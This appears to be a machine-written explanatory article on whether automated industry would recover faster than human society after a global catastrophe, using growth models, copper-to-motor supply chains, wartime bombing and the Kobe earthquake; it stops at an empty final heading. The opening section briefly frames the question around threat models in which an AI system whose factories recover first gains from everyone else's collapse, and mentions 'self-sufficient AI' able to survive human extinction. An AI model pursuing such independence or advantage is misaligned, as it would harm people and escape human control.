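# Recovery of automated industry and human society after global catastrophes

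## What recovery means and what automated industry depends on

Research on recovery from global catastrophes examines how long factories, populations and institutions take to return to their earlier level after a global shock, which is an event that disrupts production on several continents at once, such as a nuclear war, an extreme pandemic or a very large solar storm. Automation raises the further question of whether an industry run largely or wholly by machines would recover much sooner than the people around it. The recovery-speed asymmetry is the difference between the times that automated industry and human society need to regain their pre-shock levels. Its size would affect how survivors live after any large disaster. It also matters for some threat models (explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions), because an AI system or a state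 whose factories recovered first might gain from the collapse of everyone else.

If a pandemic killed a third of the workforce but left every machine intact, a machine shop that already runs unattended at night could cut metal again as soon as the power was on and someone had loaded the castings. A clothing factory with one person at each sewing machine would have a third of its seats empty, though it could fill some of them with anyone who can sew. The machine shop would probably restart first, but it makes shafts and housings, which are of little use until another plant builds them into something. It would also run only until the castings or cutting tools ran out, or until a spindle failed and the one technician who understood it was among the dead. The clothing factory would restart later and at lower output, but its production might be harder to stop.

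### What is recovering, and back to what

Industrial output is a flow, measured for example in tonnes of steel or number of motors per month. The capital stock is the machines, buildings, power lines and roads available at a given moment to produce that output. A pandemic initially leaves the capital stock intact, but output falls because some machines have nobody to run them. The stock then slowly shrinks as roofs leak and bearings seize. Bombing destroys capital stock immediately, though the workers who used it may survive in shelters.

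Population recovers much more slowly. A survivor can change jobs in weeks, but a child born in the year after the shock will not be a welder for nearly twenty years, and investment cannot shorten that. It is hardest to say when institutions and household welfare have recovered. Courts, banks and schools can formally reopen long before they work, and motor production can return to its previous level while the town around the factory still has no functioning hospital.

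Whether a society has recovered can depend on how recovery is measured. Suppose the pandemic cuts the population by a third and output by a quarter. Measured by total output, recovery has not begun. But output per survivor has risen by an eighth, so by that measure there was nothing to recover from. Neither measure is much help in judging whether the survivors have enough to eat.

Recovery time here means the time from the shock until a stated quantity (output, capital, population or income per person) is back at its earlier level. Returning to the earlier trend is a stricter test and can take years longer. For example, if a shock cuts an economy growing by 2% a year from 100 units to 70, and it then grows by 5% a year, it passes 100 again after a little over seven years. By then it would have reached about 116 without the shock, and catching up with that path takes another five years. If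 it grows at only the old 2%, it needs eighteen years to regain the level and never regains the trend. The level matters to a family that wants its former income back, but a state comparing itself with a rival that the shock spared has to catch up with an economy that has kept growing.

*How long until recovery after collapse*, part of a running review of research on societal collapse, treats recovery time as dependent on how complex the society was, how much it lost, and what level counts as recovered. Estimates that leave any of these unspecified are hard to compare. Comparing factory output with population will always show a large gap, because population would recover more slowly even without automation. Measuring automation's own contribution requires comparing automated industry with human-run industry after the same shock. The gap between industry and society is still the relevant one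 for questions of power and welfare, but automation accounts for only part of it.

### Degrees of automation

In partly automated industry, machines do most tasks but people are still needed for some, such as repair, logistics or fault-finding. For example, the Chinese appliance maker Gree automated 80% of a 480-metre assembly line for outdoor air-conditioning units, and the crew fell from over 70 people to 20, according to *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua (闫, 2026).

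A lights-out factory can run for long periods with no workers on the floor, though people outside still supply and repair it. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (roughly, "A visit to the lights-out factories"), another Xinhua report (武 and 洪, 2026), describes a machine-tool works in Shenyang at ten at night. Driverless carts bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, robot arms clamp them in place, and hardly anyone is in sight. A workshop manager there recalls that each worker used to look after at most two machines, loading and unloading them by hand.

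Fully automated industry is industry in which no task needs a person, including making and repairing the machines. Companies use the phrase far more loosely. The Austrian steelmaker voestalpine (2017) called its new wire rod mill at Donawitz "fully automated", which may be fair by the standards of mills, but the mill, which rolls 550,000 tons of wire a year, does not dig its own ore or build its own replacement rollers. Moving from a lights-out factory floor to full automation in the strict sense means also automating everything the factory depends on, which is a much bigger step than the one from Gree's line to the Shenyang workshop.

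Even lights-out running is unusual. Nieves (2026), who runs a robotics company, argues in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth* that most manufacturers are not trying for it across their plants, because it suits large volumes of very standardised goods and is expensive to design. According to Nieves, people in the most automated car plants still fit flexible components, deal with unexpected defects and adjust the process when a new model is launched.

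### An electric motor, from ore to delivery

The role of people in automated industry is easier to see by following one supply chain, the sequence of firms, materials and carriers through which a product is made and delivered. One example is the supply chain for an industrial electric motor, which is mostly steel and copper, often in an aluminium housing.

The copper starts in a mine, and mining is already partly automated. The Chilean copper company Codelco introduced autonomous trucks in 2008, according to *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026). *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (GlobalData, 2026) put the number of autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide at 5,684 as of July 2026, including trucks that are only ready for autonomy. Haulage was automated first because trucks follow repeatable routes in a controlled setting, whereas drilling,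 blasting and equipment maintenance are less predictable, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. At consoles near Perth, controllers still monitor Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, more than 1,500 km away. One mining researcher whom Evans interviewed expects underground mines to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

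Companies are starting to automate some of the harder tasks. Singh reports that in September 2026 the equipment maker Sandvik unveiled a cabinless concept drill with a robotic arm that changes the drill's bits and hammers, a small part of the maintenance that people do.

Tapping a copper smelter's furnace is hot, awkward work. Someone has to open the taphole to let the molten copper out, and later plug it. At the Olympic Dam smelter in Australia, according to a paper from the *12th International Copper Conference*, copper freezes around the flow during each tap, and operators burn away the build-up with oxygen lances to keep the path clear. The smelter and its partners are developing a robot for the job. The trade magazine Mining Technology reports that robots are increasingly taking over furnace tapping, slag removal and the stripping of metal from cathodes, so smelters may not need human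 tappers for much longer. Until then, a smelter that loses its tappers cannot safely empty its furnace. Steel production shows how far remote operation can go. At an ore plant of the steel group Ansteel, 武 and 洪 found robots patrolling and sweeping around the mills while staff ran the whole process from a control centre 2 km away.

Automation is strongest in making and assembling parts, and the Japanese firm FANUC, which makes both motors and robots, is about the best example. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes robots that cast and deburr motor parts, lathes fed by an automated warehouse, and motor plants where fetching parts, assembly, testing and packing are highly automated. Its machining factories can run unmanned through nights and weekends. But the motors also contain plastic parts, which FANUC moulds on its own Roboshot machines, and workers and robots together assemble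 the heavy parts of a Roboshot. So even a nearly automatic motor line depends on a machine that people help build. This dependence hardly matters in normal times, since a moulding machine lasts for years, but over a long recovery it limits how far the line can expand, or eventually how long it can run.

Every stage needs electricity, and people still build and repair the power stations and lines. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues that if people were still maintaining power plants and then died, even capable AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots to take over the work in time. Transport is partly automated. Rio Tinto runs autonomous trains from mine to port, but the copper, the castings and the finished motor travel mostly in ships with crews and lorries with drivers.

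### Where industry stands in late 2026

Industry in late 2026 is partly automated. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' association, counted a record five million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Over 600,000 were installed that year, and IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Robots are still few compared with manufacturing workers. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gives 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,220 by IFR's count, which is about eight employees per robot. Robot density is a crude measure of automation because it leaves out driverless trucks and plants that a few people run from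 a control room, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for industry to be able to run without people.

An industry that could recover with few or no people does not yet exist. The extreme case is what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could survive and keep growing if every human died. In January 2026, she wrote that AI clearly lacked the capabilities for this. For factories running now, we can ask the weaker question of whether a plant with more machines and fewer people gets back to work sooner than one with fewer machines and more people.

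### Two rival intuitions

Intuitively, automated industry should recover faster than human society, because machines do not fall ill, grieve, flee or need twenty years to grow up. In the pandemic case, they all remain in place and intact. When a shock does destroy machines, other machines can make new ones in months. No population can replace a tenth of its adults in a year, but robot makers could replace a tenth of the world's robots in that time if the disaster left them and their suppliers unharmed. At the 2025 rate, factories install about one new robot a year for every eight in use.

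The condition in that sentence matters a lot, and the other intuition starts from it. Machines depend on longer and more fragile supply chains than people do. A person can work, though badly, with local food and simple tools. The appliance maker TCL's Guangzhou factory complex, which has three lights-out factories, relies on 32,000 sensors and 106 cabinets of servers, according to 闫. Each of these can fail, and somebody else has to make it. Machines also wear out. IFR's figures imply that close to 200,000 robots left service in 2025, so roughly a third of the new ones only replaced losses. If the robot makers were idle, the stock would shrink every year.

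Automation also changes how much each remaining person matters. Suppose the motor chain has six stages (mine, smelter, parts, assembly, power and transport), and each depends on a single irreplaceable specialist. If each specialist has a two-in-three chance of surviving the pandemic, independently of the others, the chance that all six survive is about 9%. If each stage instead has three interchangeable specialists, any one of whom is enough, the chance that every stage still has someone rises to about 80%. Real chains have far more than six stages, and survivors can learn one another's jobs, so these figures can't be applied to actual industry. But the example shows why cutting a crew from 70 to 20 could make a production line either easier or harder to keep running. The line needs fewer survivors, but it may be easier to stop if those 20 have knowledge that nobody else has.

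Which intuition is right depends partly on whether the catastrophe mainly harms people, as a pandemic does, or machines, as a solar storm does. It also depends on how long the supply chain stays broken compared with how long stocks of parts last, and on how much of the repair work machines have taken over when the catastrophe happens.

No global shock has ever struck a heavily automated economy, so the evidence on how one would recover is indirect. Economists can use growth theory to estimate how quickly an economy rebuilds after losing machines or people, given assumptions about how far one can replace the other. Records of wars, earthquakes and plagues show how economies have recovered, but nearly all of those economies relied on human labor and could get outside help. Cold War planners studied in detail how an economy might recover from nuclear war, but only for the industry of their own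 day. Recent disasters have hit plants full of robots, which is the closest thing to a test, though on a far smaller scale than the death of a third of the workforce. For the fully automated case, there are only engineering assessments of what machines would need, forecasts of how fast robots could build more robots, and written scenarios in which someone exploits the gap.

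## What growth theory predicts when machines or people are lost

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English economist John Stuart Mill set out to explain why countries so often recover within a few years from earthquakes, floods and invasions. He argued that people continually use up and replace nearly all their wealth, and reckoned that most of England's wealth, measured by value, was less than twelve months old. An invading army therefore destroys mostly things that the inhabitants would soon have used up and had to replace anyway. Afterwards they do much the same work as before, but without the old stock to live on in the meantime. Mill thought these recoveries astonished people because they pictured wealth as something handed down from the past.

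Mill wrote that rapid recovery "mainly depends on whether the country has been depopulated". The working population has to survive the disaster, avoid starving after it, and keep its skill and knowledge. The land and most of the durable buildings also have to be intact. Mill knew that in the first years of the Swan River settlement, in what is now Western Australia, capital sometimes "perished uselessly for want of labour". His claim was therefore asymmetric from the start, since people can soon replace lost goods and tools but not the reverse.

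### Losing half the machines

The standard growth model, which the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956, makes it possible to put numbers on Mill's argument. A common version is

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is the capital stock, and L is effective labour, the number of workers multiplied by their efficiency. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. It is usually about one third, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains that this is because a fixed number of workers will eventually be fully occupied with the machines they already run.

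Diminishing returns limit how much output falls after a disaster. If half the machines are lost and all the workers survive, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or about 79%, of its earlier level. Each remaining machine produces 59% more than before because more workers use it.

Recovery then depends on investment. Suppose the workforce grows by n = 1% a year, each worker's efficiency grows by g = 2%, and a fraction d = 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. An economy with 100 units of machines has to build eight a year, five to replace worn ones and three to keep up with the growth of effective labour. If the stock is cut to 50 and the economy invests the same share of its reduced output, it builds 6.3 units a year and needs only 2.5 of them to replace worn machines. The stock therefore grows by nearly 8% in the first year, compared with 3% in normal times, and the extra growth fades as the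 stock recovers.

Near the long-run path, the gap closes at a rate of (1−a)(n+g+d), which is two thirds of 8%, or 5.3% a year, so it halves in about 13 years. Because the long-run path is itself rising, output regains its old level in between five and six years, in line with Mill's "few years". Output takes much longer to catch up with its old trend and is still about 5% below it after 26 years. Mill's England would presumably have recovered faster, since its wealth was replaced more quickly than the capital in this model, half of which is more than nine years old.

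Even 13 years may be optimistic. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *The Empirics of Economic Growth*, used a slightly lower n+g+d of 6% and got 17 years. When they added human capital, the skills a society builds by investing in education, the figure rose to 35 years. Comparing countries between 1960 and 1985, they estimated convergence rates of 1.4% to 2.0% a year, which imply half-lives of roughly 34 to 51 years. Those estimates describe poorer countries growing towards their own long-run paths in fairly ordinary times. A bombed country that still has its engineers and technical drawings might well recover faster.

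### Losing half the workers

If half the workers die and every machine survives, output falls to 0.5^(2/3), or about 63%, of its former level. Each survivor has twice as many machines and produces 26% more. But the workforce takes about 70 years to return to its old size at 1% growth a year, and never does at zero growth, which is closer to the rate in much of Europe and East Asia.

If efficiency kept improving by 2% a year, total output would return to its earlier level in about 20 years, sooner than the workforce would. That rate is optimistic for a society that has lost half its engineers and teachers. If efficiency stopped improving, output would take more than 50 years to recover. It would not return to its old trend in either case. So even without automation, the Solow model predicts that an economy would recover several times faster from losing half its machines than from losing half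 its workers.

A shortage of workers might lead firms to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which firms could build robots that do human work, but find it worthwhile only once there is enough capital per worker. A pandemic that killed half the workers would double capital per worker, and could push the economy past that threshold without any new invention. The survivors would still need to be able to build the robots, which would be difficult if the people who made robot parts had died.

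### When machines can make machines

The exponent a can differ from one third. Latham-Proença (2026) models production as a long list of necessary tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In that model, the exponent on capital equals the share of tasks that machines do. Putting higher shares into the Solow calculation, with n, g and d unchanged, gives the following results.

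| Share of tasks done by machines | Output lost if half the workers die | Output lost if half the machines go | Time to regain the old level after the machine loss | Time for the gap to trend to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 37% | 21% | 5 years | 13 years |
| Two thirds | 21% | 37% | 11 years | 26 years |
| 90% | 7% | 46% | 18 years | 87 years |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | One doubling time | Never |

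Down to the 90% row, more automation protects output against the loss of people but makes it more vulnerable to the loss of machines and slows recovery from that loss. When people do fewer of the tasks, returns to machines diminish less sharply, so a shortage of machines raises the value of each new machine by less. Long-run growth is still tied to the growth of effective labour.

Full automation removes that tie. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by Hanson, models machines that at first mostly complement human labour, raising wages, and later mostly replace it. Davidson explains that once machines can do all the work, more capital produces more output, which can be invested in more capital, and a shortage of workers never limits this loop. Output becomes Y = qK, where q is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, capital grows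 at a constant rate r = sq − d.

Machines could leave out many jobs and still do "all the work" that growth requires. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from accessory work, which isn't. In its model, output becomes linear in computing power and labour once the economy has automated the bottleneck work, even if people still do some accessory work. By this standard, an industry could recover without waiters, but it would need electricians or machines that can do their work.

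The recovery time follows directly. If a fraction f of the original stock K₀ survives, then after t years the stock is f × K₀ × e^(rt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. It is back at K₀ when

t = ln(1/f) / r

A stock that doubles every year has r = ln 2, or about 0.69. If a shock destroys 90% of it, f is 0.1 and the recovery time is 2.30/0.69, or 3.3 years. A 99% loss takes 6.6 years and a 99.9% loss about ten, so each further tenfold reduction in what survives adds another 3.3 years. The one-year doubling time is just an example, and recovery time is proportional to it. With a doubling time of ten years, a 90% loss takes 33 years to repair.

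In the Solow calculation with a = 1/3, if a human-run economy loses 90% of its machines but keeps all its workers, output falls by 54% and returns to its old level in about ten years. An automated economy that loses the same share of its machines recovers sooner only if its doubling time is below about three years. For a loss of half the machines, the threshold is a little over five years. Full automation therefore does not guarantee a faster recovery from physical destruction. Its clearest advantage is after a shock that kills people, because it does not need to wait for a workforce to regrow.

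The disadvantage of full automation is that the economy never catches up with its former path. In the Solow model, damage to the capital stock makes growth faster for a while, but a fully automated economy grows at r whether it has lost none of its capital or nearly all of it. After the 90% loss, it takes 3.3 years to regain its old level, by which time it would have been ten times larger without the shock. It remains 3.3 years behind its former path. An undamaged rival that was equally large before the disaster and grows at the same rate will remain ten times larger.

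Latham-Proença also finds a permanent loss, in this case from adopting AI late. If the full boost to growth from AI is 16 percentage points a year and a poorer country gets it ten years late, the country's income in the model stays at about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption.

Some catch-up could return if the damage were uneven. Mankiw, Romer and Weil point out that models with constant returns can still produce convergence if they have more than one sector and the sectors are out of balance. If a shock destroyed most of the robots but spared the power stations, for example, the survivors could put nearly all their investment into robots and grow faster than r until robots and power stations were back in proportion.

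A fixed resource such as land would also bring back diminishing returns, as Trammell and Korinek show, though the effect may be weak. If land accounts for 5% of income, overall technology improves by 1% a year and depreciation is 5%, the gap would take about 55 years to halve, which is too slow to be much help to a state facing an undamaged rival.

Machines may not have to replace people everywhere for rapid growth to start. In another case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines replace workers only in making capital goods, such as machinery, while consumer goods still need people. Suppose a shock kills half the workers and destroys 90% of the machines, and the machine stock then doubles every year. The machine stock returns to its old level after 3.3 years. If consumer goods follow the Solow formula with a = 1/3, their output is still 37% below its old level at that point because the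 workforce has not recovered. Each survivor could consume 26% more than before the shock, but only if whoever controlled the machines kept the same share of them making things for people.

### When machines still need some people

The smooth formulas behind the table assume that a few workers can always spread themselves over more machines. On a factory floor, at least at first, this may be impossible. A harsher rule is

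output = min(M, P)

where M is what the surviving machines could produce and P is what the remaining workers can support, both as percentages of pre-shock output. The smaller of the two sets the limit.

Suppose an assembly line has a crew of 20, like Gree's line for air-conditioning units, and each person keeps a twentieth of it running. If 14 of them die and nobody else can do their jobs, P is 30%. The line then produces at most 30% of its old output even if every robot survives, and adding a second line of robots would not increase output.

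Retraining raises the cap. Suppose each of the six survivors can train one newcomer a year without neglecting their own work, and the newcomers can then teach too. The crew reaches 12 after one year, which lifts the cap to 60%, and is more than large enough after two. If training each newcomer takes five years instead, this takes ten years. If teaching takes up half of each survivor's day, output falls to 15% before it rises. The doubling time of skilled people therefore matters in much the same way as that of robots. Retraining fails if all 20 die and too much of what they knew was tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is not written down.

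The predicted loss depends heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks, and 70% of the staff for the other tasks die. Output falls by 11% in Latham-Proença's smooth model and by 70% under the min rule. Models between these two differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is zero under the min rule and one in the Solow formula. In a task model that Trammell and Korinek review, an elasticity of one half would give a loss of 19%.

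Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economies at no more than one, so the Solow formula is at the optimistic end. With an elasticity of one half, losing half the machines would reduce output by 25% instead of 21%, and losing half the workers would reduce it by 40% instead of 37%. The min rule is far more pessimistic, but it is probably the better guide to the first weeks, when nobody has had time to retrain, redesign a process or bring in different machines. The smooth formulas become more believable over ten years, because people can then do all of these things. A partly automated industry could therefore stop almost completely in the first month and still recover well within a few years, if its machines had not rusted by then.

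### One missing input

Workers are one of several inputs a factory needs to run. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain of "weak links". When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the scarcest task limits total output, which stays finite even with an infinite supply of everything else.

Suppose an industry has 100 essential inputs, and each has a 99% chance of surviving a shock, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all survive is about 0.6%.

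An industry can usually repair or replace what it has lost. In the 99% case, there is a 92% chance that no more than two inputs are missing, and recovery then takes roughly as long as replacing the slower of the two. If that is a valve that a local workshop can copy, the stoppage might last weeks, but a large transformer could take years. A two-year stock of spare parts would also give the industry two years to find another source.

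Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. If all 100 inputs depended on one power grid with a 99% chance of surviving, and nothing else could fail, the chance of having all of them would be 99% rather than 37%. But shared dependence also makes backups less useful. Two independent suppliers for every input would raise the chance of having at least one source for each from 37% to 99%. The second supplier would not help if both used the same port and it closed, and a global shock would tend to close many ports at once.

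The formula for fully automated industry leaves out this problem because it treats capital as a single substance that makes more of itself, when real capital consists of motors, chips, furnaces and cables. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that an industrial system can make for itself, and the formula holds only if closure is complete. An industry that can make 99 of its 100 essential inputs will grow only until its stock of the hundredth runs out.

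### Markets and investment

All the smooth calculations also assume that surviving workers and machines are quickly put to their best use. Normally this happens largely through prices, credit and contracts. After a catastrophe, a smelter might be intact but unable to buy ore because its bank no longer exists, while a nearby mine has ore but no customers. Mill's argument has a similar weakness, because workers can rebuild only if they have food or something to trade for it. A state or company that controlled the whole chain from ore to robot would depend less on markets because it could allocate materials by command, but it would still need to know what had survived and where.

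Recovery depends just as much on investment. In the example where half the machines are lost, the economy keeps investing its usual share of output even though everyone is poorer. But survivors may need more of their output for food, medicine and shelter, or may see no point in building a factory that someone could seize. If the investment share halves permanently, output doesn't catch up. It falls to 79% of its old path when the machines are lost, then drifts down towards 71%.

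Fully automated industry is even more sensitive to the share of output invested. Latham-Proença quotes one set of published values in which each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, 10% of capital wears out each year, and the economy invests 56% of output, so it grows by 18% a year. At that rate it would repair a 90% loss in about 13 years. If people consumed enough to cut investment to 25% of output, growth would be only 2.5% a year and the repair would take 92 years. If people consumed nothing, the industry could reinvest all its output, grow by 40% a year and recover in under six years. If investment fell below 20% of output, the stock of machines would shrink.

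## How factories and communities recovered from disasters, wars and plague

In the Solow model, an economy regains its output several times faster after losing half its machines than after losing half its workers. No disaster provides a clean test of this prediction, because bombs also kill people and abandoned workshops decay. But bombing in the Second World War destroyed huge numbers of buildings and machines while most of the workforce survived, and the Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's people without directly damaging their tools or mills.

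### Bombed factories

In July and August 1943, British and American bombers destroyed about half the homes in Hamburg and killed around 40,000 people, under 3% of the population. Drawing on work by American investigators, the economist Jack Hirshleifer reported in *Disaster and Recovery* (1963) that Hamburg regained about 80% of its former productivity within five months, while much of the city was still rubble. He wrote the history for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

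The US government had sent those investigators to Germany to find out what the bombing had achieved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) states that, before the autumn of 1944, production in a German city usually recovered substantially within a few weeks of a raid. Most factories stood around the edges of cities, where fewer bombs fell. Bombs that did hit a plant generally did far less harm to the machine tools than to the building. A lathe can survive when the roof above it collapses, and a crew with tarpaulins can have it running again long before anyone rebuilds the roof.

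Ball bearing production was more vulnerable because about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. After a raid in August 1943, production there fell to 35% of its earlier level, and a second raid in October again did severe damage. Bombers did not return for four months. A newly appointed official with first claim on men and materials moved production to other sites, engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Bearing production did not return to its old level until the autumn of 1944, about a year after the raids, but the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

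The Survey judged that the attack on railways and canals was what finally disorganised the German economy. Coal piled up at the mines while factories a few hundred kilometres away ran out of it, so many undamaged machines stood idle.

For about three years after the surrender in 1945, what became West Germany had more industrial capital than before the war but produced much less. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that its industrial capital in 1945 was about a fifth larger than in 1936, because wartime investment had outweighed the bombing and normal wear. Yet in 1946 the British and American zones produced only about a third as much as in 1936. Transport was in ruins, coal and food were scarce, and firms trusted the currency so little that they preferred to hoard goods. After the authorities introduced a new currency in June 1948 and lifted many price controls, recorded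 industrial output rose from around half its 1936 level to nearly 80% by the end of the year. Abelshauser argued that the recovery had begun earlier and that firms had been hiding some of their output, so the reform probably contributed less than those figures suggest.

West German output per head had returned to its pre-war level by the early 1950s, and Japan's by the mid-1950s. West Germany's economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s and 4% or 5% in the 1960s, while Japan's grew by roughly 9% or more a year across both decades. This fits John Stuart Mill's observation that countries recover quickly from devastation. But the growth is weak evidence about reconstruction, because both countries were also adopting American technology and moving farm workers into factories. West Germany had also gained some eight million refugees and expellees by 1950.

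*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing facilities at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later wrecked university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the bomb damage was similarly uneven. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output by about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. The effect of the bombing faded after the war, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. The ratio would probably be smaller for a rolling mill, because most factory work depends less on rare individuals than research does. The ratio may be a better guide to the effect of losing the few people who know how to fix an automated plant.

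### Bombed cities

Factory output can recover in a city that people have abandoned for good, so population should be considered separately. In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2001) used the Allied bombing of Japan to test whether a huge temporary shock permanently changes where people live. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. The cities that shrank most because of bombing between 1940 and 1947 then grew most up to 1960, by almost exactly enough to cancel the loss. Davis and Weinstein later found that a typical bombed city also recovered its share of Japanese manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before.

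These studies compare each city's size with that of other Japanese cities. If bombing had halved every city, their relative sizes would not have changed, and the method would have shown no damage. So Davis and Weinstein's result shows that people and firms return to good locations when the rest of the country can supply them, but it doesn't show how long Japan as a whole needed to recover.

Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of the bombing literature, reports that West German cities followed roughly the Japanese pattern of recovery, but East German cities recovered less well. Both groups had suffered the same kind of damage under the same wartime government, which suggests that the post-war economic system made the difference.

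Evidence on recovery within cities is mixed. Using digitised records of Hiroshima, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the city's internal structure, including its dense centre, recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. They attribute this to people and firms wanting to be near one another, so that each one that returned made the centre more attractive to the next. The model they fitted to the data also had an outcome in which the centre never recovered, because people who expected others to stay away would have had good reason to stay away too. By contrast, *Destruction from Above*, by Harada, Ito and Smith, found that the Tokyo neighbourhoods most damaged by air raids were still socially and economically worse off decades later.

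Planning decisions after a disaster also affect who can return. *Urban Reconstruction and Population Redistribution* (2026) uses census records to follow Tokyo's districts after the Great Kanto Earthquake of 1923, in which fire consumed much of the city. The authorities redrew plots in the burned area, which left less land for housing, and real rents there rose. The new plot layout influenced population more than the zoning rules that planners had drawn up before the earthquake did.

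### Kobe, 1995

The earthquake that struck the Japanese port of Kobe on 17 January 1995 is the best-documented case in which industry seemed to recover much sooner than the people around it. It destroyed property worth $95–147 billion, roughly 2.5% of Japan's yearly output, and killed over 6,400 of the about four million people in the affected area, or roughly one in 600. In economic terms, this was close to a pure loss of capital. The port, then the sixth-busiest in the world, lost nearly all its container berths, and the earthquake damaged about 80% of the factories making non-leather shoes, a local speciality.

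In *Economic Lessons of the Kobe Earthquake* (2000), the American economist George Horwich gave an optimistic account of what followed. He argued that if enough knowledgeable people survive, "the physical capital will tend to re-emerge almost spontaneously", which is Mill's argument in modern terms. In *What happened to Kobe?* (2013), duPont and Noy used more years of data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The table combines the two accounts.

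| Measure | Time after the earthquake | State of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Trade through the port | 1 year | Almost normal |
| Manufacturing output | 15 months | 98% |
| Port capacity | Just over 2 years | 98% |
| Population of the prefecture | 5 years | Almost back on its expected path |
| Output per head in the prefecture | 8 years | 9% below its expected path |
| Output per head in the prefecture | 13 years | 12% below its expected path |

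The expected path is an estimate of what would have happened without the earthquake, which economists call a counterfactual. Japan had already entered a long slump, so extending Kobe's earlier growth would have exaggerated the loss. duPont and Noy instead built a "synthetic" version of Hyogo, the prefecture that contains Kobe, from a weighted average of prefectures unaffected by the earthquake. They fitted the weights so that the average followed the real Hyogo as closely as possible over the 20 years before 1995. The average regularly included Fukuoka, which also has a large port city, and the industrial prefectures of Aichi and Shizuoka. The gap between the real and the synthetic Hyogo after 1995 is the estimated effect of the earthquake.

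duPont and Noy checked how easily such a gap could arise by chance by repeating the calculation for other prefectures, as if each had had an earthquake in 1995. Hyogo's later fall in output per head was unusual compared with the results for those prefectures, but its population was not unusual after the first couple of years.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Horwich's evidence ended before output fell below its expected path. In duPont and Noy's estimates, output per head in Hyogo first rose above that path, partly because of reconstruction spending, and fell below it only later. The losses up to 2008 totalled almost 70% of a year's income for each resident, or about $172 billion for the prefecture, which is more than the highest estimate of the direct damage. These losses occurred even though local government spending rose by at least 15% in each year after the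 earthquake.

Some of the contrast also comes from different baselines. In 2011, the New York Times and the New Yorker both repeated Horwich's 98% figure, but the Times gave it as a share of manufacturing's pre-earthquake level and the New Yorker as a share of the level it would have reached without the earthquake. These baselines are nearly the same after 15 months in a stagnant economy but can be far apart after 13 years.

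The port shows that a facility can recover without regaining all its business. Its capacity was almost fully restored by March 1997, but through 2009 the number of cargo ships it handled never exceeded 88% of the earlier figure. Shipping lines had switched to other ports, such as Busan in South Korea, and some had no reason to switch back.

duPont, Noy and colleagues (2015), in *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster*, repeated the exercise with 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards. Fifteen years on, Kobe City had about 2% fewer people than its synthetic twin, which was within the range of chance. Nishinomiya, a neighbouring city closer to Osaka, had gained 10%, apparently because people moved there from the devastated centre and found work in Osaka. Kobe itself lost income, factories and manufacturing jobs and gained service businesses, which usually pay less. So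 manufacturing in Kobe recovered quickly and then declined, and residents' incomes declined with it.

Fujiki and Hsiao (2015), in *Disentangling the effects of multiple treatments*, also found that Hyogo fell behind, but they attributed this to structural change in its economy and found no lasting effect of the earthquake itself. Whether that is right depends on what would have happened to Kobe's older industries without the earthquake. If a shoe firm that closed in 1995 because of the earthquake would have closed by 2000 anyway, the earthquake didn't cause its absence in 2008. But if the firm closed because it couldn't afford a new building, the structural change is partly an effect of the earthquake. duPont and colleagues answer that their comparison already allows for the decline of manufacturing in similar cities, and that manufacturing declined more in Kobe.

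Evidence from individual plants suggests that some damage lasted. Cole, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Disasters and Spatial Heterogeneity in Damages*, matched Kobe's manufacturing plants to surveys of damage to each building. Plants in badly damaged buildings were more likely to fail for up to seven years afterwards, while the survivors became more productive for a time. Regional totals could therefore have been almost back to normal in 1996 while many firms in the region were slowly failing.

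Kobe's recovery suggests that an industrial region's production and its people's livelihoods can recover at different speeds. Automation had little to do with the difference, since both the factories and the port depended on people throughout.

### Whole countries after natural disasters

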